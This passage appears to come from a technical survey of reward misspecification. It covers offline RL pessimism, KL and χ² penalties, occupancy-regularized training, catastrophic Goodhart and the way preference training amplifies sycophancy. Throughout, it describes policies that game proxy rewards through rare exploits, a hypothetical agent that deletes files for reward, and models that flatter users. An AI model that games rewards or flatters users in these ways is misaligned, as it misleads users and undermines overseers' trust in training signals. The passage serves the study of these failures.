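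For Hopper, the medium log comes from a single policy, while the training history comes from many policies of varying skill. Switching ATAC from the medium log to the training history raised its score with the true reward from 84.8 to 101.5 but lowered its worst score with a wrong reward from 91.5 to 48.1. On Walker2d, the same change left the score with the true reward nearly unchanged at 85.7 and lowered the worst score from 72.7 to 42.3. The training histories also contain worse behavior on average and have less length bias, so breadth may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible assumes that the reward is right.

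*DiWA* (2025), which presents a method for improving robot policies inside a learned model of the world, reports a more realistic failure. As a baseline, the researchers trained CQL on recordings of people playing freely with a robot. The classifier that labeled the recordings caught 98 percent of successes, but only 41 percent of the moments it marked as successes were real ones. Every run diverged. The researchers attribute the divergence to the false labels, the scarcity of successful behavior in the data, and extrapolation errors, but they didn't test these causes separately.

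### Using wrong rewards to test benchmarks

These results make offline algorithms harder to compare, because a method can score well either by making good use of the reward or because few policies that stay close to the log do badly. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. They also estimate positive bias by dividing the best possible score by the gap between it and the worst score obtained with a wrong reward. With 100 as the best possible score, the estimate for ATAC is about 12 on Hopper's medium log and 1.7 on HalfCheetah's. The estimate requires scores under the true reward, so it is more useful for checking a benchmark than for deciding whether to trust a proxy.

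Some later studies have adopted this control, but nobody seems to have published a full replication. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards to identify logs unsuitable for testing methods that learn from preferences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains IQL with the true reward and with zero rewards, and finds that the results from learned rewards fall between these two scores for most tasks. Shin, Dragan and Brown independently saw similar robustness to zero and random rewards on D4RL's locomotion logs, which Li and colleagues learned after submitting their own work.

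Language models are similarly insensitive to wrong rewards when they learn from earlier attempts placed in their prompt. In *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), models given flipped rewards for those attempts still improved well beyond the baseline on every benchmark, and random or missing rewards worked about as well as true ones. The setting has no pessimism toward missing data, so this doesn't test Li and colleagues' explanation. But here too, the examples account for much more of the improvement than their rewards do.

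### Removing unsafe data before training

If pessimism keeps an agent inside its data, removing unsafe behavior from the data should make the agent safer. The theorem supports this if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within the data. With enough data and pessimism, the learned policy then has only a small chance of reaching an unsafe state, even if the reward is wrong. Engineers therefore don't need to collect examples of harm, such as injured patients, to teach an agent to avoid it.

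Li and colleagues tested the idea on 16 logs from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for a simple point robot and a car. They deleted every transition with a safety cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest without changing the algorithms. An agent counted as safe if its average total cost was at most about 34.

ATAC met this limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, though on one of them its rounded cost equaled the limit, and PSPI met it on 6. The best specialized safety method for each task met it on 7, and those methods had the full logs and explicit cost targets. ATAC also earned less reward than the specialized method on 11 tasks. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. The specialized methods also struggled on most of those, and Li and colleagues suggest that safe behavior may be hard to learn from the logs. They call the results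 preliminary, with only three training runs per setting.

Deleting the unsafe transitions from the log requires knowing which ones are unsafe, which is part of what the reward function was supposed to specify. Any hazard that nobody has labeled stays in the log.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, training only on transitions that avoid unsafe states. It first fits an imitation policy to these transitions, but this policy can still give some probability to behavior outside the safe data. The method therefore uses the imitation policy only as a constraint when training the final policy, rather than relying on imitation alone for safety.

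### When the data favor bad behavior

The same constraint can keep an agent behaving badly. Li and colleagues warn that a log's bias may conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the right reward won't produce the right behavior. They give the example of a log that reflects racial or gender bias, which changing the reward labels can't easily correct. The same problem arises with the commuters who all speed past a school. If every policy that stays within the log includes speeding there, a new penalty for speeding won't affect which policy is chosen.

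Bad behavior can have this effect even when it makes up only part of the log. *CAWR* (Hu, 2025) studies methods, including IQL, that use a KL constraint to keep a policy close to the log. As good actions become rarer in the log, the best policy under the constraint moves further from the best unconstrained policy. In the earlier example with two actions and a β of 0.5, training raised B's probability from 10 to 45 percent. If B had started at 1 percent, the same training would have raised it to only about 7 percent, even with a correct reward. Hu's remedy is to use poor actions less often in training and to choose a loss that is less sensitive to them. This requires using the logged rewards to estimate which actions are poor.

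## Why similar action probabilities can still lead to bad outcomes

Even with a sound reference policy, a small KL penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained policy behaves well. Small changes in action probabilities can add up over a long task. An extremely rare answer can also have such a large proxy reward that the penalty for producing it hardly matters. Penalizing differences in how often the two policies visit each state helps keep small changes from adding up. Replacing KL with the χ² divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily, helps prevent many of the rare errors.

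### Small changes that add up

Laidlaw and colleagues show how small differences in actions accumulate in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy monitors a patient's glucose level and gives insulin. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. The reference policy imitates a conventional insulin controller. A policy that optimizes the proxy can keep its action probabilities close to the reference policy's by giving slightly less insulin each time, but the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

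A penalty on action probabilities depends on the size of a change in dose, regardless of its consequences. Suppose the reference policy's doses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Shifting the average dose by 0.2 units in either direction gives a KL divergence of 0.02. A policy that lowers every dose by this amount therefore gets the same penalty as one that raises doses when glucose is high and lowers them when it is low, even though the second policy could well be an improvement. Making the penalty strong enough to discourage the first policy would also discourage the second.

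Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their counterexample has four states. The agent spends 75 percent of its time in two of them whatever it does, and in those two the proxy and the true reward agree. We can call the other two "healthy" and "ill", where illness is permanent. The true reward is 1 for healthy and −1 for ill, and the proxy reverses these values.

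With a discount of 0.99, the reference policy moves from healthy to ill with a probability of 1 percent per step and spends 12.5 percent of its time in each state. A policy that doubles this probability to 2 percent has a KL divergence of only 0.004 in the healthy state, but it spends 16.7 percent of its time ill. The true return falls by 0.083, and the proxy return rises by the same amount. Because the KL divergence averaged over all states is 0.0003, β would have to exceed about 250 to discourage the change.

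For a task ten times as long, with a discount of 0.999 and probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 percent, the harm is the same but β would have to exceed about 2,600. Any penalty a designer fixes in advance will fail on some sufficiently long task. The theorem covers KL, χ² and the other divergences in their family, with any scaling.

### A bound for correlated proxies

To get a guarantee, Laidlaw and colleagues first say what makes a reward function a reasonable proxy. They call r̂ a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward r is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

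ρ = average over d_ref of [ (r̂ − J(π_ref, r̂)) / σ_r̂ ] · [ (r − J(π_ref, r)) / σ_r ] > 0

Here d_ref is the occupancy measure of the reference policy, and σ_r̂ and σ_r are the standard deviations of the two rewards over it. Each bracket measures how far a reward is above or below its average, in standard deviations.

For any policy π that stays within the states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits, they prove that

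[ J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r) ] / σ_r ≥ (1/ρ) · ( [ J(π, r̂) − J(π_ref, r̂) ] / σ_r̂ − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ²(d_π‖d_ref) ) )

The left side is the gain in true return over the reference policy, and the first term in the large parentheses is the gain in proxy return, both in standard deviations. The last term is a penalty for changing where the agent spends its time. It uses the χ² divergence between the two occupancy measures:

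χ²(d_π‖d_ref) = Σ over s and a of d_π(s, a)² / d_ref(s, a) − 1

The delivery robot from earlier went from spending 60 percent of its time in corridors, 39 percent in offices and 1 percent on the staircase to spending 50 percent in corridors, 30 percent in offices and 20 percent on the staircase. If we count only states, this change has a χ² divergence of 3.65, nearly all of it from the staircase, and a KL divergence of 0.43. If ρ is 0.5, the proxy return must rise by 1.65 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement in the true return.

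The proof subtracts ρ times the standardized true reward from the standardized proxy. Over the reference policy's behavior, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from d_ref to d_π changes any quantity's average by at most its standard deviation times the square root of χ². Rearranging gives the bound.

In the healthy-and-ill example, ρ is 0.5 and the change in occupancy has a χ² divergence of 0.028. The penalty of 0.144 exceeds the proxy gain of 0.083, so a designer who maximizes the right-hand side of the bound would prefer the reference policy. The actual loss is 0.083, below the 0.12 that the bound allows.

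The actual loss here is as bad as this correlation permits. To find the worst case exactly, write the standardized true reward as ρ times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it, and choose the most harmful remainder. With g as the standardized proxy gain, the worst possible gain in true return is

ρ · g − √( (1 − ρ²) · (χ² − g²) )

This bound is positive exactly when the simpler one is, so both work equally well for deciding whether a policy is certain to improve. They can still rank policies differently. Liu and colleagues' 2026 method trains a policy against the worst-case reward in the whole correlated set.

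The designer needs a value for ρ, which depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's behavior is at most 10 percent of the true reward's variance, ρ is at least 0.9. But checking this requires accurate measurements of the true reward on that behavior. In the sales example, where miscounted refunds made the worse script look better, the correlation is −1 when the reference policy uses each script half the time. The definition excludes that proxy, but a designer who trusted the recorded success rates couldn't tell.

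Maximizing the bound also doesn't guarantee an improvement over the reference policy. Copying the reference policy makes both sides of the bound zero, so the best policy under the bound is never worse than the reference policy. However, for every ρ, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy raises both rewards but no policy raises the bound above zero.

### Penalizing changes in occupancy

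Dropping the constants from the bound gives an objective to train on:

max over π of J(π, r̂) − λ · √χ²(d_π‖d_ref), with λ = σ_r̂ · √(1 − ρ²)

A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty λ. The difficulty is that nobody can compute occupancy measures directly for a large task. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), estimates their ratio by repeating four steps:

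1. Run the current policy and the reference policy in the environment.
2. Train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell their states and actions apart. When it is fully trained, its output is the logarithm of d_π/d_ref.
3. Lower the proxy reward of each state and action in proportion to the estimated ratio.
4. Update the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on the adjusted rewards.

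ORPO clips the penalty because the exponential of the discriminator's output can become very large, and training without clipping failed with numerical errors. Clipping also weakens the theoretical support for the method, because in the theory the penalty for visiting a state the reference policy never visits is infinite.

The table shows the median true return over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Values closer to zero are better. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown rules using a proxy that omits their political downsides.

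| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Action KL | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| Action χ² | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 |
| Occupancy KL | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 |
| Occupancy χ² | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 |

In glucose control, action penalties prevented the disaster, but none of those Laidlaw and colleagues tried (14 strengths of KL and seven of χ²) beat the reference policy. An occupancy penalty recovered most of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. Nearly all of this gain came from comparing occupancy rather than action probabilities, since occupancy KL did almost as well as occupancy χ².

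The results in the other two environments are less striking. In traffic, the action penalties already captured most of the available improvement. In the pandemic simulator, an occupancy penalty that counted only states did better, at −10.24 with KL and −10.68 with χ², but still fell far short of training on the true reward. An occupancy penalty can limit the damage from omitting political cost, but it gives the policy no information about that cost.

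These results depend on the right penalty strength, λ, which was chosen using the true reward. In glucose control, policies trained with the occupancy χ² penalty beat the reference policy for λ from 0.005 to 0.025. At 0.05, the trained policy scored −113.3, well below the reference policy. In theory, a stronger penalty should bring the policy closer to the reference, so errors in the estimated ratio or unstable training probably caused this drop.

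### Language models and agents

For a language model that answers a single prompt, action and occupancy penalties are the same, because training doesn't change which prompts it receives. That leaves the choice between KL and χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and χ² penalties using a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters provided the proxy reward, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 ± 0.27 and the best χ² penalty reached 16.94 ± 0.07, where ± gives the standard deviation over five runs. The difference of 0.13 is less than half the KL runs' standard deviation, so it is weak evidence that χ² gives better answers.

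The evidence that χ² is easier to use is somewhat stronger. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the median win rate against the reference policy was 52.8 percent for χ² and 51.5 percent for KL. The χ² runs all scored between 52.0 and 54.0 percent, while one of the five KL runs dropped to 11.9 percent. The χ² penalty also beat the reference policy's score at five of the nine strengths tested, over a hundredfold range, whereas KL did so at only two neighboring strengths. These results all come from one small language model and one pair of reward models.

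Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to differ for language agents that hold long conversations or use tools. How much they differ depends on what counts as a state. If each token is an action and the state is the text so far, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the sum of the action divergences, with later tokens discounted. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for text that only the model writes. The proof seems to extend to agents if the state is the full transcript, because a tool's replies are equally likely under both policies given the same transcript, so their probabilities cancel when the policies are compared.

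The occupancy and KL penalties can differ when the state describes something outside the transcript, such as the contents of a database. An agent could write quite different commands and still end up with the same database. A KL penalty on the text would count all of those differences, which an occupancy penalty on database states would ignore.

Small changes in action probabilities can add up over a transcript. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps, and the reference policy deletes an important file with a probability of one in 100,000 at each step. The chance of at least one deletion is 0.5 percent. If training raises the probability to one in 1,000 per step, that chance becomes 39 percent, but the KL divergence is only 0.0036 per step and 1.8 in total. At a β of 0.05, the total penalty is 0.09. If the proxy wrongly adds 0.25 to the score of any run with a deletion, the increase in score outweighs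 this penalty on average.

### Rare answers with extreme proxy rewards

A KL penalty covers large overstatements of reward on rare actions, but only up to β · log(1/p), where p is an action's reference probability. Kwa and colleagues study errors that grow faster than this as actions become rarer. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Financial returns are a familiar example.

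Their theorem says that if the reference policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof constructs one:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let F(t) be the reference policy's probability of producing an answer with a proxy reward above t.
2. Raise that probability to c/t for some constant c, keeping the relative probabilities of the answers above t unchanged, and lower the rest evenly to make room.
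3. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c, because the policy collects more than t with probability c/t.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/F(t)). For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

The next table works this out for c = 10. In the heavy-tailed case, F(t) is 1/t³. In the light-tailed case, it is e^(−t).

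| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t after the change | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more. With a heavy tail, the policy can get this gain with almost no penalty by making larger errors less often. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is close to zero, so the true return is no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

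Increasing β doesn't solve the problem. The constraint derived earlier requires the average of exp(Δ/β) over the reference policy's actions to be at most 1, where Δ is how much the proxy overrates an action. If Δ has a heavy upper tail, that average is infinite at every β. Kwa and colleagues point out that penalizing KL divergence between occupancy measures doesn't help either.

However, the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training would have to find them, and in the heavy-tailed case at t = 1,000, the reference policy produces a suitable answer once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed β is more likely to raise both the reward and the KL divergence, which might improve the true reward. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence near a target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy trained this way can raise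 it more by making its errors more extreme than by improving its answers.

### When the errors are light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favorable result. If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true return of the best penalized policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

Independence means that bad answers are no more likely than good ones to receive inflated scores. This is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores excellent and terrible answers exactly, but its errors on middling answers, those with a quality between −1 and 1, are large and equally likely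 to go either way. The highest proxy scores then nearly always go to middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting for higher and higher scores eventually gives an average quality of no more than 1.

Dependence between the reward models' errors and answer quality may also explain why Gao and colleagues found overoptimization in 2022. Kwa and colleagues suggest that answers with inflated scores may have features that make them worse. They also consider the possibility that the reward models in Gao's study had heavy-tailed errors.

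To see which kind of tail occurs in practice, they tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because one statistical plot contained an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

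Since random samples rarely include extreme cases, Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, while the chat model's texts averaged 0.33. The chat model would produce this sequence with probability about e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average proxy reward, so exploiting it would not be worthwhile.

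These tests are reassuring about those two models, but they measured the distribution of scores, not errors. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Engineers can rule out heavy tails by limiting the proxy reward to a fixed range, but this can introduce a new error if the true reward does take large values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would treat a large loss and a ruinous one the same if both fell below the lower limit.

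### A χ² penalty for preference training

The χ² divergence rules out many of the bad policies that KL allows. For the three rows of the last table, the heavy-tailed changes have χ² divergences of about 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million, so the penalty rises as the errors become rarer and more extreme. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality behind Laidlaw and colleagues' bound implies that the average reward can rise by at most the reward's standard deviation times the square root of χ², so a large rise requires a large χ² when the standard deviation is fixed. This protection requires a finite standard deviation. If F(t) were 1/t^1.5, the standard deviation would be infinite, and the χ² divergence would shrink toward zero as KL does.

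Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply this divergence to preference training. They are concerned with reward errors that arise because the data contain too few comparisons of some answers. Their method, χ² preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for an answer. DPO's loss compares β · log z for the preferred and rejected answers, while χPO compares

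β · (z + log z)

and clips the difference to a fixed range. The added z comes from a χ² penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which the method keeps because a χ² penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and DPO's derivation breaks down when that happens.

With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty can multiply an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R/β. Under KL alone, the limit is about e^(R/β). If R is 1 and β is 0.05, these limits are about 21 and 485 million.

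Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two risky answers with probability only 1/(2n), and a worthless answer the rest of the time. One risky answer is worth 1 and the other 0. There is a good chance that the data include neither, so training may pick the wrong one.

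Suppose it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05. The KL-penalized policy gives the bad risky answer 96 percent of the time, and its average true reward is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. With the combined penalty, the policy gives the bad answer about 0.5 percent of the time and the safe answer more than 99 percent of the time, and its average true reward is about 0.50.

A larger β would have prevented most of the damage here. At a β of about 0.145, the KL-penalized policy gives the safe answer 94 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that tuning β can't always make the KL penalty work.

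Their main guarantee resembles the one for pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), the count-based offline method. It measures how well the reference policy's data cover a policy π by

C(π) = average over π of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)

If β suits the comparison policy π\*, then with high probability the learned policy π̂ satisfies

J(π\*, r) − J(π̂, r) ≤ constant · R · e^(2R) · √( C(π\*) · log(N/δ) / n )

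where N is the number of policies under consideration and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows with how poorly the data cover π\*, the one policy we want to match. DPO's guarantees generally require good coverage of every policy it might choose.

The penalty also holds back good policies that differ from the reference, by an amount proportional to β · C(π\*). If rewards are at most 1 and β is 0.05, a perfect answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million can become only about 21 times as common, so it stays very rare.

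Choosing β is also difficult because the best value depends on C(π\*), which the designer doesn't know. A default proportional to 1/√n works for all comparison policies at once, but the loss grows in proportion to C(π\*) instead of its square root. If C(π\*) is 100, reaching the same loss as with the ideal β takes 100 times as many comparisons.

The factor e^(2R) can make the guarantee useless for rewards with a wide range. It is about 7 when R is 1 and 22,000 when R is 5, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor. Huang and colleagues say the factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model and appears in all earlier analyses.

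The guarantee also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. Under this assumption, more comparisons make the learned reward more accurate for answers the reference policy gives often. If people consistently prefer flattering answers to honest ones, the method treats that preference as part of the true reward, and the χ² penalty for flattery is small when the reference policy already flatters often.

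## Mistakes the reference policy already makes

A penalty for departing from the reference policy gives little protection against mistakes that the policy often makes. Suppose a language model can give three answers to a prompt. Answer A is sound, B is flawed but common, and C is rare and exploits an error in the reward model.

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
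| A | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 39.9% | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.1% | 5 | −10 |

The reference policy's true return is 0.59, and always giving A would earn 1. The odds rule for the KL penalty gives these results:

| β | A | B | C | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 45.2% | 45.7% | −4.47 |
| 1 | 34.5% | 62.4% | 3.1% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 47.4% | 52.0% | 0.6% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 57.6% | 42.3% | 0.1% | 0.56 |
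| Copy the reference | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.59 |

Raising β from 1 to 2 makes C more than five times rarer but lowers B only from 62.4 to 52.0 percent. Stronger penalties bring B closer to 39.9 percent, but never below it. A β under about 0.48 pushes B below that, but only because C replaces it. A has the lowest proxy reward, so no β raises it above 60 percent. A χ² penalty can't either, since it is also zero when the policy copies the reference.

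Maximin planning can do better or worse than this, depending on the ambiguity set. The next table lists each candidate's rewards for A, B and C in order.

| Ambiguity set | Maximin policy | True return |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −10) | Always B | 0 |
| The same, plus (1, 0, −10) | Always A | 1 |
| The same, plus (−20, 2, 5) | B 91%, A 9% | 0.09 |

In the first set, one candidate gives C a disastrously low value, so the planner avoids it, but both candidates give B too high a value. The second set adds the true reward, which lowers B's worst case to 0 while A's stays at 1, so the planner switches to A. The third set keeps the true reward but adds a candidate that gives A a disastrously low value, and the planner moves most of the way back to B. A wider set can therefore correct a mistake that all the earlier candidates shared, provided it includes the true reward and leaves out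 candidates that wrongly make the best option look disastrous, whereas a stronger KL penalty can only return the policy to the reference.

The correction also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If the planner scored each policy by its gain over the reference policy, the second set of candidates would lead to about 59 percent A, 41 percent B and no C. B is worth one point more than A under one candidate in that set and one point less under another, so moving far toward either A or B risks a loss.

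### Common bad actions and missing good ones

Answer B is a blind spot of commission, meaning a bad action that the reference policy often takes and the safeguard lets through. Blind spots of omission are good actions that the reference policy never or almost never takes.

An omission would be an excellent answer D, with a true and a proxy reward of 3, that the reference policy gives one time in a million. At a β of 1, the trained policy gives it about four times in a million. Lowering β helps D, but it helps C more, because C has a higher proxy reward. C also starts out a thousand times as common as D, so it stays at least that much more common at every β. Without C, lowering β to about 0.08 would be enough to raise D's probability to one half.

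Bad actions that the reference policy already takes are much easier to correct if the proxy gives them low scores. If we replace the proxy in the example with the true reward, B falls to 20 percent at a β of 1 and to 0.4 percent at a β of 0.2. The KL penalty limits the correction but doesn't prevent it. A common mistake survives a weak penalty mainly because the proxy scores it highly. But a good action missing from the reference policy can stay missing even when the proxy scores it correctly.

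He and colleagues tested an image generator for omissions. They trained it on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts for ten or eleven, which the original model almost never got right.

| Training | Correct with 10 objects | Correct with 11 objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 9% | 7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 28% | 15% |
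| Their own method | 38% | 18% |

The stronger penalty held back most of the new skill, but the weaker one held back almost none of it. The paper's own method did best, but it combines a selective penalty, resets and extra credit for variety among good images, so the result doesn't show which of these helped. Removing the penalty altogether made the images worse, as it did in the text-rendering test. On prompts with several objects and attributes, the human preference score fell from 9.70 to 6.73.

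### Why the reward model tends to share the mistakes

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between the reference policy's own answers. If engineers draw 10,000 pairs from the reference policy in the example, about 4,800 compare A with B, about 20 include C, and there is a 2 percent chance that any include D.

For B, the problem is the judgments. Suppose people prefer B to A 73 percent of the time, perhaps because B sounds more confident. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rate gives B its one-point lead in the proxy. With 4,800 comparisons, the estimate of the rate is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points, so the reward model learns the wrong preference very precisely. For D, the reward model has no data to learn from and must extrapolate.

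Comparisons also can't reveal a flaw that every answer shares, because they only determine differences between rewards. A flaw in nearly every answer is almost as hard to detect. If 92 percent of answers flatter the user, only about 15 percent of random pairs contain one answer that flatters and one that doesn't.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what a reward model learns from such mixed pairs. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. The analysis takes the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one, averaged over the mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices and there is enough data, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when the result is positive.

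A majority of votes for agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient, because the statistic averages log-odds. A few agreeing answers that people reject almost every time can outweigh many that win narrowly.

People who rate answers may favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that having someone else rate them would therefore produce less sycophantic models.

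### How training amplifies a tilt toward agreement

Once the reward favors agreement, KL-penalized training makes agreement more common. Let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues show that the best penalized policy raises this share by

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy's agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its other answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. If B is the agreeing answer in the example and β is 1, the formula gives 0.399 × 0.601 × (7.39 − 2.96) / 4.73, or 0.225, which is the rise from 39.9 to 62.4 percent.

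The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the reference policy agrees with the user half the time, and close to zero when it almost always corrects the user or almost always agrees. A very sycophantic reference policy therefore has little room to get worse, so a small change during preference training doesn't mean the reward is sound.

Suppose the reference policy gives agreeing answers with probability p, and the penalty for departing from it has weight β. When the penalty is strong, optimizing the proxy reward increases the probability of agreement by about p(1 − p)/β times the difference in average proxy reward between agreeing and correcting answers. When the penalty is weak, the highest proxy rewards matter most, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

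Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two groups of answers, so part of the gap may come from tone.

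Under best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from. The reward favored correction on most prompts, though, so preference training need not raise sycophancy everywhere.

### How much sycophancy comes before preference training

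Measurements at successive stages of training fit this mixed picture. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after preference training with DPO or a similar method. The fine-tuned model is the usual reference policy.

Three tests measure sycophancy. The first counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues against it. The second counts how often the model agrees with a user's stated opinion, where 50 percent is neutral. The third scores the model's personal advice for undue validation, vagueness and acceptance of the user's framing. Each cell gives the percentages of sycophantic answers after pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training, in that order.

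| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Agrees with an opinion | Flatters in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 65.9, 53.4, 48.0 | 71.4, 91.8, 91.8 | 41.2, 76.6, 74.2 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 78.4, 60.5, 63.8 | 71.6, 79.6, 81.8 | 52.9, 83.9, 87.9 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 59.0, 50.9, 45.1 | 72.1, 84.8, 92.0 | 47.5, 74.5, 73.7 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model already had at least 92 percent of the score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which raised OLMo 3's agreement with opinions by a further 11.7 points.

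The training data also suggest that the reference policy learns sycophancy during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example for two of the three model families, but fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples. But the preferred answers in the preference data triggered the pattern more than the rejected ones in every family, so those labels also favor sycophancy.

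Fine-tuning and preference training may be less separate than they look, because much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. A reference policy can therefore inherit the mistakes of an earlier model's reward, and nobody working on the new model can inspect that reward.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies by separating two behaviors. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families and measured the probability of each answer directly. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every pretrained model gave the claimed answer a higher probability, and the increase was larger when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger.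 *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that traces this kind of deference in one model to the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

Models mostly start giving in to users' objections after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models that Yao and colleagues could test usually kept their answer. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had held most firmly. This behavior was already present after fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

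The high scores that Yang and colleagues report for pretrained models on the first test seem to conflict with this. But the two tests may measure different things, because Yang and colleagues used free-form answers and a series of increasingly forceful arguments, while Yao and colleagues used single-letter answers and a bare objection. Both studies found sycophancy in the fine-tuned models, which are the ones a KL penalty keeps the policy close to. Neither study covers the largest commercial models.

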